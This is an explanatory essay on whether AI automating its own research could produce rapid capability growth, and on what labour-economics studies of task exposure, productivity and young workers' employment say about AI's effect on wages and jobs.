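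Fully automated AI research doesn't exist, so nobody can observe its *r*. Eth and Davidson relied on past comparisons of research effort and algorithmic improvement in software fields such as computer vision. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without new chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used a central estimate for *r* of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at the top about 0.6 times as long. Their model also varies the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

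These percentages come from a simulation based on judgements. The range for *r* includes values that would lead to an intelligence explosion and values at which progress would fizzle out. The historical data come from human researchers, who may run out of ideas at a different rate from machines.

### Scarce chips and harder ideas

In the model, more researchers produce more research. But AI research also requires chips, because researchers test most ideas by training AI models. Epoch AI has estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its released models. A million AI systems doing research might achieve little more than a thousand if they had to share the same supply of chips.

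Eth and Davidson reply that good researchers choose their experiments better and run them at a smaller scale, and that more efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power. How much this helps depends on whether thinking can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

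The supply of chips may tightly limit how fast automated researchers can improve AI. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that improvements in algorithms had helped very large models much more than small ones. If this is true of algorithms in general, a new training method will do little until someone builds a data centre large enough to exploit it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern may instead reflect researchers' incentives. Companies were buying more chips every year, so their researchers had every reason to look for methods that suited large models and little reason to look for others. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for other methods, but nobody knows whether equally good ones exist.

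Research also gets harder as a field matures. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But ideas can get harder to find and still arrive quickly enough to sustain the loop. Over some four decades, research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled about twenty times, which makes *r* roughly 5. The only reason chip density did not explode is that, for most of that period, denser chips did not do the work of chip designers.

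In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving machines would grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Sustained accelerating growth is rare, so he thinks anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. He expects ideas to become harder to find, and bottlenecks and physical limits to hinder growth. He finds the evidence that David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom offer for such growth too weak to overcome these reasons for doubt.

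Thorstad also questions what is growing. Doubling a machine's computing power does not make it twice as intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in playing strength. Similarly, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency does not imply a thousandfold gain in intelligence, and *r* measures only efficiency.

Thorstad's argument weakens the case for a runaway intelligence explosion more than the case for machines that eventually exceed people by a wide margin. Even if every doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points to a machine's chess rating, the rating climbs faster when the doublings come faster. And steady gains were enough to take chess programs past the world champion and then far beyond him.

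### What the companies report about their own research

Until recently, this debate had almost no evidence about AI doing AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures, but these are all self-reported, and both companies have an interest in how capable their models look.

Anthropic calculates an "R&D Automation Index" from internal work records, including Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at this level in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under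 close direction. None of the work was at AL5.

OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

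These figures measure activity rather than progress, and OpenAI is fairly candid about that. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so AI can't explain the whole increase. Planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue and often had to step in on the longer tasks. Perhaps the most persuasive detail is that researchers post fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help, apparently because agents now fix the problems.

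Automating most of a project can speed up the whole much less than it speeds up the automated part. If AI does 80 per cent of the work a hundred times faster and people do the remaining 20 per cent at the old pace, the project still takes a little over 20 per cent of the original time. That makes it not quite five times as fast, and even infinitely fast machines could not make it more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already faces this limit because human review of code has become the new bottleneck.

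### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Their answer is the product of three quantities, which has to exceed 1:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research effort} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability}$$

The return to research is *r*, which they estimate at about 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources companies put into research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that scale the last quantity is about 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

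The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, which gives a product of roughly 0.6. The conclusion that the loop is not self-sustaining rests on this self-reported figure, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the figure much too high, and a lower one would strengthen the conclusion.

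The estimate for algorithms is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that counts every stage of training and has efficiency growing tenfold a year. The table shows the product under both estimates and for a twofold gain in staff productivity, which is the upper end of what technical workers reported to METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents.

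| Gain in staff productivity | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | Efficiency grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds 1, and that figure is probably too high, since research inputs have also been growing faster recently. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, the data are uncertain, and a factor of two could determine whether the loop is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each ECI point on research to keep rising, because newer models are more useful to researchers than older ones.

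A loop below the threshold can also speed up progress considerably. In the simplest version of the model, a constant product of 0.6 makes steady progress 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the feedback, as long as people keep adding resources. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that determines whether each improvement leads to more or less improvement in the next cycle. Because progress can be rapid while that number is below 1, the threshold is hard to see from outside, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

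Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to ASI. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in "narrow" abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a machine can quickly check its own results. Those abilities may be enough to improve algorithms without making a system better at medicine or diplomacy. The loop might also stall on whichever part of the research AI cannot improve. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI cuts one's share to almost nothing, overall efficiency can at most double.

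### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this whole debate focuses on the wrong stage. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI will change society through the same slow process as earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people can remain in control of it throughout. But they also write, "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

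AI reaches society in stages, which run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with a built-in assistant. Then people take up the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Laboratories can develop new methods very fast, but they have little influence over how soon people and organisations adapt. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came roughly forty years later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

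Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but an independent study found that it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise distrust exam results as a guide to AI's economic effects, because passing the bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work.

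In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. They argue that what matters for society is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which is different from intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but vastly more power, because they have better tools and institutions. AI could be one more such tool. A brilliant system without access to money, machinery or networks can do very little, and people decide how much access to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI. They also doubt that more intelligence always brings better results. For example, they think chance limits how well anyone can forecast elections or wars, and that trained people may already be near that limit.

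The two authors have since extended the argument. *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) denies that reaching any level of capability would have sudden effects. *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) points out that scientists publish far more papers than they used to without making correspondingly faster progress, and warns that AI might widen this gap. The companies' counts of code and experiments may likewise be a poor measure of progress. The authors' September 2025 guide to the essay stresses that a "normal" technology need not be mundane or predictable.

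The writer Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption is already much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, since employees use chatbots at work whether or not their employers have a plan. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes many of the same points with another year's evidence. But this reply is only partial, because using a chatbot is different from reorganising a hospital.

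A more serious difficulty is that the feedback loop needs very few adopters. Hospitals, courts and factories could take forty years to adopt AI without slowing the loop, provided that a handful of AI companies use it for their own research. Those companies have the expertise and the motive, and no regulator has to approve their internal tools. Within about three months, OpenAI's agents went from working less time than the staff to working three times as much. If such companies reached ASI first, the rest of society would start adapting only after a far more capable technology already existed.

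Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded part of this. In a November 2025 article written jointly with the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, they agreed that a sufficiently strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They doubt that it will arrive so soon. They can also argue that a company cannot learn medicine or management from code alone, because it needs results from real hospitals and offices, which come only as fast as those institutions work. The disagreement is thus about whether skill at tasks that can be checked quickly carries over to other tasks. The evidence from inside AI companies provides little information about that, because most of it concerns code.

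### What the forecasts date

Few forecasts give a date for ASI. Most concern an earlier step in the loop or a later effect on work, and some come from people with a stake in the answer. Jack Clark, for example, whose forecast is in the table below, co-founded Anthropic. METR ran a small pilot study with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. AI Impacts, which studies the long-term prospects of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey of experts in 2025.

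| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | an AI system that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR pilot study, August 2025 | "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better software, grows three times as fast | by 2029, 20% (median expert) or 8% (median superforecaster) |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | ASI, in one detailed scenario | around the end of 2027 |
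| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | generative AI assists 18% of working hours in the United States | 2030 |

The AI Futures Project described a scenario, but not all of its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year. In December 2025, the group released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its earlier model had. The group revises its forecasts regularly, so any single date is soon outdated.

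The two AI Impacts results should make readers cautious about all such numbers. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, since an occupation consists of tasks. Yet the researchers' answers to the two questions were 69 years apart. Many of them probably had no settled view and were swayed by the wording of the questions.

The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected changes closer to those Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The median expert thought that by 2040 AI would have mattered about as much as electricity or the car, although the panel gave a 32 per cent chance to an impact on the scale of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution.

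An earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2022, comes closest to asking about ASI. It asked researchers to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then estimated the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within another thirty years, and the median answer was 60 per cent. Most of these researchers thus expected machines to go far beyond human ability eventually, but in an explosion like the one in Davidson and Houlden's model, machines would do so in a few years or less.

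## What does research on automation and jobs measure?

The AI researchers who answered those surveys had to imagine machines outdoing people in whole professions. Labour economists usually divide a job into tasks, pieces of work that an employer could give to a person or a machine, and study what happens to workers when machines take over some of them.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane developed this approach in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They wanted to know why computers had reduced demand for clerks and raised demand for graduates. They argued that a computer could do only routine tasks, such as adding up invoices, for which a programmer could write explicit rules. It could not negotiate a contract, but it could give a negotiator better figures more quickly, which made her more valuable.

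Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, give the equation behind this argument:

$$Y = (L_r + K)^{\alpha}\, L_n^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $L_r$ is routine labour, $K$ is computers, $L_n$ is non-routine labour, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The plus sign means a computer can fully replace a routine worker. The multiplication means production also needs non-routine workers, however many computers there are.

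Suppose that $\alpha$ is one half and that there are 100 workers of each kind and no computers. Output is 100, and in a competitive market every worker earns 0.5. If computers are then added that do the work of 300 routine workers, output doubles to 200. Non-routine workers' pay doubles to 1, because each of them now has four times as much routine work to build on. Routine workers' pay halves to 0.25, because they compete with the computers. Workers as a group earn 125, up from 100, and the owners of the computers get the other 75. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, falls from 100 per cent to 62.5 per cent.

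In Jackson and Kanik's model, which includes an industry that produces AI, routine workers whom AI can replace stay employed but move to tasks that AI does not do, and earn less. Pay for doctors, teachers and managers, whom the model treats as irreplaceable, rises in line with GDP. Pay for the engineers who build AI rises even more.

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added new tasks to this framework in several papers from 2018 onwards. In their account, a new machine displaces people from some tasks, which reduces the demand for labour. It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks. Technology can also create new tasks. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, uses programming as an example. The work includes planning a program, writing its parts, putting them together, finding the errors and checking that the result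 does what the client wanted. If AI writes some of the parts, each program takes fewer hours of human work, but clients may order more programs, so the number of programmers could rise or fall.

New tasks have been important in the past. Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

Making workers more productive does not guarantee them higher pay. If AI lets accountants complete twice as many audits but clients want only a few more, the price of an audit falls and accountants may earn less. Acemoglu thinks that most tasks cannot easily replace one another, so this problem should be common. He expects AI that makes workers more productive to raise wages only slightly and, like automation, to lower labour's share of income. In his model, new tasks for workers raise both wages and labour's share.

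The task approach helps explain why two centuries of mechanisation did not end paid work. It also assumes that there will always be tasks for which people are worth hiring. This assumption appears in the equation above as the term $L_n$, which includes no machines. People need not be better than machines at these tasks if the machines cost more or have more profitable uses elsewhere. But economists have to guess which tasks these are, and earlier guesses have become outdated. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane gave medical diagnosis, legal writing and truck driving as examples of non-routine work, and machines now do parts of all three.

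### Exposure estimates since 2013

An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. The most famous estimate, in Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), started from judgements about whole occupations rather than a count of tasks. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and applied it to 702 occupations, using data on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each required. They concluded that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what would be technically possible, and did not claim to predict how many jobs would disappear.

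Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), they used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and put only 9 per cent of jobs at high risk. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but only about a quarter of these clerks said that they worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Both studies used similar assumptions about what machines could do, so most of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent comes from rating individual workers' tasks instead of whole occupations.

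Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced the standard estimate of how much work is exposed to language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality. Human raters and GPT-4 judged the tasks from written descriptions in a United States government database, and GPT-4 classified 19,265 tasks. The researchers estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent had at least half.

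Frey and Osborne found low-paid workers most at risk, but Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, finds that exposure to language models is highest for people who earn more than about four fifths of workers. He used a second scale by Eloundou and colleagues, which rates how much of each task AI could complete. By his estimate, AI could do 75.5 per cent of office and administrative work, 47.5 per cent of legal work and 2.6 per cent of cleaning and grounds maintenance.

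None of these percentages is a forecast of job losses, which also depend on demand. For example, if AI halves the time that half of a solicitor's work takes, each case needs 25 per cent less labour. If lower fees then bring in a third more cases, the firm needs as many solicitors as before. If they bring in only a tenth more, it needs about 17 per cent fewer, even though the work is equally exposed to AI.

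The last few tasks in a job can also greatly affect how many workers an employer needs. Arnon estimates that AI could do all the work in only about 1 per cent of American jobs, but between 90 and 99 per cent of the work in more than a quarter of them. Employers would still need people for the second group of jobs. They may need far fewer if each worker can now handle ten times as many cases, or almost as many as before if the remaining work is what takes longest to get right.

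### How Acemoglu gets 0.66 per cent

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, used exposure to estimate how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. He relied on Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result about small improvements in a competitive economy. If a task accounts for 1 per cent of GDP and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.1 per cent more productive. The total productivity gain from AI is therefore the share of GDP that comes from the tasks it affects, multiplied by the average percentage cost saving on those tasks.

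He calculates the first of these by multiplying two numbers. He estimates from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, weighted by each occupation's wage bill, that about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI. He then assumes that firms could profitably use AI for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, which gives 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks.

The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. Their example is a bakery with five bakers who spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could do the checking, but it would save only about $14,000 a year in wages, much less than it would cost to build and maintain. Acemoglu applies the 23 per cent figure to every kind of AI because he has no other, and concedes that this is "not an innocuous step".

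For the saving, he averages two experiments. In one, professionals with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks about 40 per cent faster. In the other, an AI assistant raised the speed of customer-service staff by about 14 per cent, although the best fifth of them did not improve at all. The average is 27 per cent, which applies only to labour costs. Labour makes up about 53.5 per cent of the cost of the affected tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4 per cent. The complete calculation is

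$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. After ten years, it would be about 0.66 per cent higher than without AI. GDP would rise somewhat more because firms would also invest more. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, reports an estimate of about 1.1 per cent, apparently from an earlier draft.

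Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 per cent is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He calls a task easy if success is simple to observe and depends on a few clear actions, as in boiling an egg or writing a standard piece of code. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because the causes interact and nobody has a large, reliable record of which diagnoses were right. On hard tasks a model has to learn by imitating people, and he expects it to perform about as well as the average person it imitates. Allowing for this lowers his estimate by about a quarter.

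This distinction fits GPT-6 Astra's uneven results fairly well. Mathematics is easy in Acemoglu's sense, no matter how difficult people find it, while the success of a long research project is harder to judge.

### Which inputs would superintelligence change?

Some of Acemoglu's inputs look doubtful even for today's AI. Arnon argues that Acemoglu misread the scale behind his exposed share of 20 per cent. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do, and scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle category contains tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 per cent. Acemoglu counts only tasks above half, and he excluded this category because he took its score of 0.5 to mean exactly 50 per cent. Including these tasks and adjusting the other weights doubles the exposed share to 40 per cent. If Arnon describes the scale correctly,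 Acemoglu's estimate should also double.

The 23 per cent figure may be too low for language models, because a bakery has to commission its camera system but can rent a chatbot for a monthly fee. But making a chatbot work reliably with a firm's own records can also be expensive, and there is no estimate for language models as careful as Svanberg's.

The table shows what happens to the result when one changes the inputs and keeps the formula.

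| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Average saving of 37%, by including an experiment with programmers | 0.9% |
| 40% of tasks exposed, as Arnon estimates | 1.3% |
| Every exposed task profitable to hand to AI | 2.9% |
| 40% exposed and all of them profitable | 5.8% |
| Every task exposed and profitable, with no labour cost left | 53.5% |

The first five rows describe AI that is useful but limited. Arnon's own forecast also falls in this range. He allows for gradual adoption and improving technology, and expects productivity to be 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075.

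Superintelligence would belong near the last row. By definition, it could do almost every cognitive task, so the exposed share would rise to cover all office work, and physical work too once robots were good enough. The saving could be far above 27 per cent, because an employer saves the whole wage when a machine works alone. Acemoglu's claim about hard tasks would also fail, since a superintelligence would be much better than the people it had learned from. The number of tasks that would be profitable to automate is less certain, because a superintelligence that cost $1,000 an hour to run would not replace many bookkeepers.

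The 53.5 per cent in the last row is not a forecast, because Hulten's theorem ignores the gains from moving workers and machines to new uses. Ignoring them is reasonable when the change is small. If machines did all the work, those gains would account for most of the effect, and economists need different models for that case.

Acemoglu also assumes that AI will not significantly improve science and invention within the ten years, and he does not estimate the value of new tasks. The LessWrong essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that a paper about AI's effects on the whole economy should not leave out the most important ones. His assumption about science is defensible for a forecast that started in 2024, since new drugs and materials take years to reach the market. In a passage that Walsh quotes, Acemoglu acknowledges that his estimates would change considerably if AI affected many more tasks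 or became able to make discoveries.

The 0.66 per cent figure is therefore not evidence against an intelligence explosion. The calculation excludes by assumption the effect expected by people who think AI will soon automate AI research.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI has already affected employment. It uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers since generative AI came into wide use. This estimate controlled for shocks to individual firms, so it should not simply reflect companies that were shrinking anyway.

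In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The original figure of 13 per cent is not comparable because it used a different measure. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed.

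Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. The 19 per cent gap is the ratio of these two changes (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81), so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young people's jobs in the more exposed occupations disappeared. Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some of the young people missing from the more exposed ones may have taken other jobs.

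The details suggest that AI contributed to the declines in employment, which are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it to assist workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find declines for young workers in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge, and growth for experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. A beginner in accounting, for example, has mostly textbook knowledge, and language models are trained on the same textbooks.

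Interest rates are unlikely to fully explain the gap, although economists at Google blamed them, according to Fortune (2026). Rates rose sharply in the year ChatGPT came out, and higher rates make firms cautious about hiring, which often affects beginners first. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or control for exposure to interest rates.

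Education is a more serious problem, because the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for it. If young graduates were having a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, exposed occupations would still look worse than others because they employ more graduates. Some of the gap appeared before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. After improvements to the data, the estimates that control for firms' overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they depend more on the details of the method. The economists describe their results as patterns, not as proof that AI caused them.

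SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other studies find similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain from 2022 onwards. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to one company's customers. These studies tell us less about the cause, since interest rates rose in both countries. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include a monthly update of the payroll figures, which should soon show whether the gap is still growing.

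### Why a Danish study found almost nothing

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 exposed occupations it studied. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and 2024 and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared similar workers whose employers did and did not encourage chatbot use, before and after the chatbots arrived. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

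Danish chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time. This is compatible with the 27 per cent saving in Acemoglu's calculation, which applies only to tasks in which people use AI. If they used it for a ninth of their work and saved 27 per cent there, they would save 3 per cent overall. Across the whole economy, Acemoglu's inputs imply a labour saving of about 1.2 per cent, so the Danish figure does not suggest that his estimate is too high.

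The Danish survey also found that about 8 per cent of workers had new tasks. Some teachers, for example, now check whether pupils used ChatGPT for their homework, which is probably not the kind of work that optimists about new tasks expect.

The Danish and American results can both be right. Humlum and Vestergaard's main estimates concern the pay and hours of people who had jobs, while the American gap seems to come from firms hiring fewer people. A company that keeps all its staff but recruits two graduates instead of four would hardly affect the Danish estimates but would widen the American gap. The Danish data also end in 2024, before companies had the more capable agents of 2025 and 2026. Pay may also react slowly in Denmark because unions and employers negotiate much of it collectively.

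The studies also make different comparisons. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workers within the same occupations. The Stanford study is one of several that combine an exposure measure with employment records to compare how occupations fare, an approach described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. If AI reduces demand for all customer-service staff, including those who never use it, a comparison between users and non-users won't show the effect. A comparison between occupations will, but it will also include the effects of anything else that happened to customer service in those years.

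### More code, but not many more downloads

Employment figures do not show whether AI helps firms produce more. Software is a good industry in which to study this, because programmers adopted AI early and much of their work is publicly recorded. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but that releases of finished software had risen by only 30 per cent and downloads had not risen to match.

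Judging by the amount of code alone, AI would seem to have nearly tripled programmers' output, but finished releases are closer to what customers buy. The gap between the two measures probably reflects the other work needed to publish a product, such as testing, reviewing and deciding what to build. AI companies have met the same limit in their own research. Downloads also depend on demand. People have limited time for new apps, and an extra app may do little for them that their old ones did not.

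This evidence is a reason for caution about Acemoglu's 27 per cent, because the experiments behind that figure also measured the speed of single tasks. But the evidence has limits too, since a company that writes software for internal use may save a lot of money without publishing anything, and firms often need years to reorganise around a new tool. Low output gains in 2026 may therefore mean that AI is not very useful or that the gains have yet to arrive.

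### What happens when every job is exposed?

Studies like the Stanford one measure AI's effect by comparing more exposed workers with less exposed ones. Economists use the less exposed group to estimate what would have happened without AI, which works only if AI has left that group largely unaffected. If a superintelligence reduced employment by 30 per cent in every occupation, economists using the method that showed a 19 per cent gap in 2026 would measure no gap at all. The fall would be clear in total employment, but they would have to establish its cause in some other way.

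The studies also cover only the machines that firms were using when economists collected the data. The Danish workers had the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which nobody considered superhuman in every area. Their unchanged pay is good evidence about those chatbots but very weak evidence about a machine that could do the whole job, because most of the reasons for the small effect, such as the need for people to check the results, would no longer apply. A fall in hiring is equally weak evidence that superintelligence is near, since spreadsheets also replaced a good deal of junior office work and were not a step towards general intelligence.

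Labour-market data are more informative about the speed of adoption, which is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will change society slowly. Arnon cites a survey in which 26.4 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Earlier technologies such as the personal computer and the internet typically reached 40 to 50 per cent of workers within a decade of their first mass-market product. So far, generative AI has spread somewhat faster, although the survey includes workers who use it only occasionally, for example to improve an email.

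Even good adoption data would give little warning if AI companies automated their own research first, because they employ too few people to affect payroll figures for the whole economy.

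## What happens to wages and growth if machines can do every job better?

The task approach assumes that some work will always need people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) drops that assumption and writes an economy's output as

$$Y = A\,F(K,\ L + M)$$

$L$ is labour, $M$ is machines (AI computing power and robots), $K$ is other capital such as buildings, and $A$ is the level of technology. The plus sign means that machines can fully replace workers, as in Autor, Levy and Murnane's equation, but here they can do so in every job.

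Suppose output is $\sqrt{K(L + M)}$, where $L$ is the number of workers, $M$ is the number of people whose work machines do, and $K$ is other capital. The economy starts with 100 workers and 100 units of other capital. As in the earlier example with routine workers, adding machines that do the work of 300 people doubles output from 100 to 200 and halves the wage from 0.5 to 0.25. If investors respond by expanding other capital to 400, output reaches 400 and the wage returns to 0.5. Workers then earn what they did at the start, but the economy is four times as large, so labour's share of income has fallen from a half to an eighth.

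Whether wages would hold up even this well depends on what stays scarce once labour no longer is, and economists disagree about that.

### Comparative advantage

A person who is worse than a machine at every job can still be worth hiring. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. The gains come from differences in how much of one good each country gives up to make more of another, a principle economists call comparative advantage.

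Suppose a machine can produce 20 designs or 10 meals in an hour, and a cook can produce one design or five meals. Although the machine is better at both, an hour of her cooking frees half an hour of machine time, enough for ten more designs. If machine time costs $80 an hour, an employer gains by hiring her at any wage below $40 an hour.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the common comparison that AGI is to people as people are to ants. Even if the gap were that large, trade might be worthwhile, because an hour AGI spends on one task is an hour it can't spend on another.

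Ricardo's argument shows that a trade exists, but not that the weaker party can live on the proceeds. It also assumes that each country's workforce is fixed, whereas the owners of machines can keep adding machines. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Acemoglu's co-author Pascual Restrepo explains what this changes. While machines are scarce, they might all be used to make designs while people do the cooking. As machines are added, the number of designs grows but the number of meals doesn't, so eventually it becomes worthwhile to have machines cook too. People can still cook, but the cost of the machine time needed to make a meal then sets its price.

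### A falling ceiling on wages

The cook can earn at most $40 an hour, because above that the employer would use the machine. If the computing that replaces an hour of her work halves in price every year, her maximum wage falls to $1.25 after five years. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking, and employers will still want to hire her at $1.20, but she could not live on that at today's prices.

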